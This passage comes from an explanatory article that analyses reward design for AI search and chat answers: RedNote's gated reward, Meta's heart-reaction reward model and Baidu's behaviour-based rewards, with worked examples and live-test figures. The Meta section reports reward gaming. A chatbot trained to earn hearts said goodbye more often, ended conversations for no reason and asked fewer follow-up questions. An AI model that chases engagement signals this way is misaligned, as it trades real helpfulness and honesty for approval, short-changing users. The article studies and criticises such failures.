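| No self-contradiction | 59.7% | 64.2% | 78.2% |
| Overall preference | 70.9 | 72.1 | 86.5 |

The generative reward model performed at about chance on the first two rows but reached 70.9 on overall preference. A scorer can therefore predict fairly well which answer experts will prefer while being almost useless at spotting invented claims.

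The overall comparison used 2,800 pairs, which gives a margin of error of less than 2 points, so SearchLLM's lead is not due to chance. Writing out criteria explains little of the lead, because the method that writes criteria for each query beat the generative reward model by only 1.2 points. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead to their repeated calibration with experts. That calibration also teaches the judges RedNote's own standards, and the experts who labelled the test pairs presumably applied the same standards.

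SearchLLM's advantage almost disappears on outside knowledge, the criterion closest to measuring truth. The two alternatives have identical scores there, perhaps because both gave nearly every answer the same verdict. Expert calibration seems to have made the judges much better at comparing an answer with its sources, but it did much less to help them recognise when the sources are wrong.

Even good judges often get at least one verdict wrong when they check several criteria. Wu and colleagues report accuracies of 78.2% to 94.2% on six of the nine bottom-line criteria. If errors were independent, all six verdicts would be right for only 44% of answers. That share is probably higher for ordinary answers, because the team built these tests from answers with known faults.

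### Multiplying instead of adding

The reward multiplies a gate, which depends on the bottom-line criteria, by a weighted average of the usefulness scores:

reward = gate × usefulness

gate = [(s₁ + δ)/(1 + δ) × … × (sₘ + δ)/(1 + δ)]^(1/m)

Each s is a score from 0 to 1 on one of m bottom-line criteria, and δ is a constant set to 0.01. The gate is 1 if an answer passes every criterion. Without δ, a single zero would make the whole reward zero, so every answer with a failure would be rated equally bad, and the calculation would become unstable near zero.

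If an answer fails one criterion completely and passes the rest, the gate is (0.01/1.01)^(1/m):

- with three criteria, 0.0099^(1/3) = 0.21
- with nine criteria, 0.0099^(1/9) = 0.60

The answer therefore keeps about 21% of its reward in the first case and 60% in the second. Wu and colleagues list nine criteria but don't state the value of m, which could be nine, or three if each of the three groups supplied one score.

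The difference changes which answer ranks first for the rice query. Suppose the search returned only the official advice, so answer A's two-week claim fails the check on claims. Suppose also that A scores 0.9 for usefulness and the blunt but correct answer B scores 0.5. B passes every check, so its reward is 0.5. With three criteria, A's reward is 0.21 × 0.9 = 0.19, and B ranks first. With nine, A's reward is 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54, and A ranks first despite its false claim.

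If the check on outside knowledge also caught the error, the gate would fall to 0.36 and B would win again. Making δ smaller is a weak remedy. Wu and colleagues describe the bottom-line criteria as non-negotiable, but even with δ at 0.0001, an answer that failed one of nine would keep 36% of its reward.

A gate is still stricter than an average. If the bottom-line factor were a plain average of nine scores, one failure would reduce an answer's reward by only 11%.

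### How SearchLLM scored

The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500,000 queries from RedNote's logs, including some that had led to complaints. Training used GRPO, with 16 answers to each query. For comparison, it trained versions with a weighted sum of the same criteria and with the generative reward model.

| Training | Hallucination | Basic quality | Format | Use of evidence | Usability |
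|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 91.8 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 58.1 | 79.4 |
| Generative reward model | 93.4 | 98.7 | 96.7 | 59.8 | 84.5 |
| Weighted sum | 97.1 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 58.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated reward | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 70.9 | 91.0 |

Higher is better in every column, but all these scores come from the reward system. The last two models were trained on that system's judgments, so their scores may be high partly because its judges miss some flaws. The generative reward model's version had to be trained with a different scorer, which puts it at a disadvantage here.

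The table also gives only limited support for the gate. Wu and colleagues argue that a weighted sum sacrifices reliability for usefulness, and they report seeing this at times during training. But by the end, the weighted sum had raised all three bottom-line scores above the imitation model's and achieved about four fifths of the gated version's improvement on hallucination. The gate's clearest advantage was in the use of evidence, which belongs to the second layer.

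A blind test provides better evidence that the answers improved. Experts compared answers to 1,000 queries side by side and preferred SearchLLM's more often than the other models'. They judged factual consistency, safety, richness, conciseness and logic, which are much the same qualities the reward measures. The test therefore shows that SearchLLM learned RedNote's standard, but not whether the standard is right.

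### What the live test measured

In a live test, also called an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of its product and compares what they do. RedNote gave each version 10% of its traffic over the same period in 2026. Compared with the imitation model then in production, SearchLLM changed two main measures:

- **Valid consumption**, the share of sessions in which the user stayed on the answer for more than five seconds, rose by 1.03%.
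- **Repeat searches**, in which the user immediately rephrased the query, fell by 2.81%.

These changes are relative, so a valid consumption rate of 60%, for example, would rise to about 60.6%, or six more sessions in every thousand. Both changes were statistically significant, and random assignment makes it very likely that the new model caused them. The live test compared SearchLLM only with the imitation model, so it can't show how much the gate contributed.

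RedNote also left a few subject areas out of the training data. SearchLLM did well in those too, which suggests that it had learned more than patterns specific to the topics in that data.

It is harder to say whether such gains make users better off. At a typical reading speed of four words a second, answer B in the rice example takes three and a half seconds to read, so a user who got the right answer and left would not be counted as having a valid consumption. Reaching the two-week claim in answer A takes about seven seconds, so a user misled by it would be counted. The misled user would also have little reason to search again.

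Live tests seldom measure whether answers are true, because users rarely report this. RedNote, however, has people audit a sample of answers each day for severe failures, such as safety risks and obvious hallucinations, and Wu and colleagues report that these failures remained rare. Subtler errors, like calling a fungus a bacterium, could easily pass the audit.

A company has little reason to publish a test that went badly, so the published results may well be accurate and still give too favourable a picture of what usually happens. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because only the operator has the traffic.

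### Heart reactions as labels

Expert labels are expensive, and experts may not want the same things as users. Meta therefore trained a reward model on the "Love" reactions that people can add to replies from Meta AI, its general chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this model, which predicts the probability that a reply will receive a "Love" reaction.

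One reason for choosing hearts was that people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs up. People who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often, so this doesn't show that earning hearts makes people return.

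Users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues built a dataset of a million examples, raising that share to 10%, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it.

Each example contains one reply and no alternative to compare it with. To test how much this matters, the team took a public dataset of preference pairs and discarded one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs. That is encouraging, but the labels still came from people who had compared two answers to the same prompt, whereas a heart reaction may depend as much on the user's mood or the rest of the conversation as on the reply.

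The model was very good at predicting the effect of updates. Han and colleagues averaged the model's scores over the same 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of the chatbot, then compared the averages with changes in the live rate of hearts. The correlation was 0.95, though with only ten versions the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

Two features of this test made the task easier. Averaging over thousands of prompts cancels many errors in individual scores, much as it does when relevance labels are used to rank whole search systems. Also, none of the ten versions had been trained directly on the score, so none had learned to exploit it.

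Han and colleagues would not use the model alone to approve updates because it mainly captures a positive tone. It was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users seldom mark with a heart.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot on rewards for hearts, helpfulness and safety, changing only the weight given to hearts. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

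| Weight on hearts | Predicted probability of a heart | Change in live hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The predictions had risen by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the live rates. We would expect a gap in this direction if training had begun to exploit the score's errors, but the margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain it.

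The fall in the Bradley-Terry score for helpfulness, from 1.53 to 1.28, implies that people would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues describe the fall as a 16% loss, but a percentage change in Bradley-Terry scores means little.

The chatbot learned to say goodbye more because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason, and it said goodbye repeatedly when one user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which have little in common with looking up a fact.

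To fix this, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is helpful enough, instead of adding the heart and helpfulness scores. RedNote's gate works on the same principle.

### Likes, dislikes, views and clicks

Baidu has used behaviour from its search engine. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *The Real, the Better*, placed generated answers above the search results for randomly chosen queries and recorded how people responded. They collected about 100,000 combinations of query, answer and behaviour, and summarised the behaviour as

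reward = (likes − dislikes) / (page views + clicks)

Each count x is converted to log(1 + x), so that a few very popular queries don't dominate, and then placed in one of several equal bands.

Suppose an answer has 1,000 views, 50 clicks, 20 likes and 5 dislikes. Leaving out the bands and using natural logarithms, the reward is (3.04 − 1.79) / (6.91 + 3.93) = 0.116. With 500 clicks instead, the reward would fall to 0.095. With the likes and dislikes swapped, the same increase in clicks would raise the reward from −0.116 to −0.095. In this formula, more clicks only move the reward closer to zero, although Jiang and colleagues class clicks as a positive signal.

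Accuracy affects this reward only if users notice an error and react to it. An answer that nobody likes or dislikes gets a reward of zero, whether it is right or wrong.

Many search queries never recur, so Baidu often had just one answer to a query and nothing to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways around this:

1. They trained a classifier to predict users' behaviour from a query and an answer, then used it as a reward model.
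2. They trained two models against each other. One receives a query with a description of the desired behaviour, such as many likes, and writes an answer to match. The other tries to tell whether a combination of query, answer and behaviour came from the real logs. Once trained, the first model always receives a description of the most favourable behaviour.

The second method can keep learning as users' behaviour changes, and it needs no annotators.

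*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger Baidu system that includes the second method. One component plans how to tackle a complex query, another carries out the searches, and a third writes the answer. Human annotators compared the system's results with those of Baidu's ordinary web search. For simple queries, wins and losses balanced out. For complex queries, the new system's wins exceeded its losses by 13% of all comparisons. Complex queries included questions that no single page answers, such as whether Julius Caesar was older than Emperor Wu of Han.

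Baidu also ran a live test on 1% of its traffic. Users changed their queries 1.45% less often, daily active users rose by 1.85% and time spent rose by 0.52%. Because the test compared the system with ordinary search, these results are evidence for the system as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the behaviour reward.

### When one behaviour can mean success or failure

Search companies have long treated more than 30 seconds on a clicked page as a sign of success. With a list of links, a visit that long probably means the user found something useful. This measure works less well when an AI overview appears above the links. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, point out that a long visit may then mean the overview left out what the user needed, or that it answered the question and made the user curious about something related.

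One of their cases shows the same problem with both of RedNote's measures. A user searched for "Conference poster layout", had the overview on screen for 42.6 seconds and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". By RedNote's definitions, the long viewing time would count in the overview's favour, but the user complained that the overview was too verbose. The second search might count against the overview, but it seems to have built on the overview's layout advice, and the user didn't tick the option for an answer that wasn't what they wanted.

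To study this more widely, Wang and colleagues collected 6,589 searches from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine. Users rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 in a questionnaire below the overview. The table gives the correlation between these ratings and various automatic scores on 1,318 test queries.

| Basis of the score | Correlation with reported satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the retrieved text (four measures) | 0.03 to 0.08 |
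| Fixed rule about clicks and new queries | 0.18 |
| Relevance of the answer (three measures) | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Fixed rule about viewing time | 0.29 |
| Language model's prediction from query and answer | 0.34 to 0.37 |
| Statistical models using behaviour and answer quality | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.46 |

Faithfulness had almost no relation to satisfaction, perhaps because few users check the sources. Errors in the automatic faithfulness scores may also partly explain the result. The relation would also look weak if most of the overviews were well supported, because faithfulness would then vary little. Still, a company that trained only on satisfaction would probably have little incentive to improve faithfulness.

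In Wang and colleagues' method, a language model interprets each behaviour separately, using the query, the overview and the text of any page the user viewed or opened. It labels the behaviour as a sign of satisfaction, a sign of dissatisfaction or neither, and finally predicts a rating.

Training rewards accurate ratings and sensible interpretations. To obtain reference interpretations, the researchers had a larger model explain each case five times and kept only the explanations that led to the user's actual rating. They then took the majority view of each behaviour, and kept only the behaviours that changed the predicted rating by at least a point when removed individually. Without the reward for interpretations, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.41.

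No human checked the reference interpretations, but users had given reasons for their ratings, and the method identified at least one of those reasons in 50% of cases, compared with 40% without the extra reward. Even so, a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in satisfaction.

Wang and colleagues suggest using predicted satisfaction as a reward for training overview models. However, their method relies on data about what the user did, and nobody has yet used a newly generated answer. In a version without special training, removing behaviour from the input lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35. A system choosing among candidate answers would have to rely on these weaker predictions or on simulated user behaviour.
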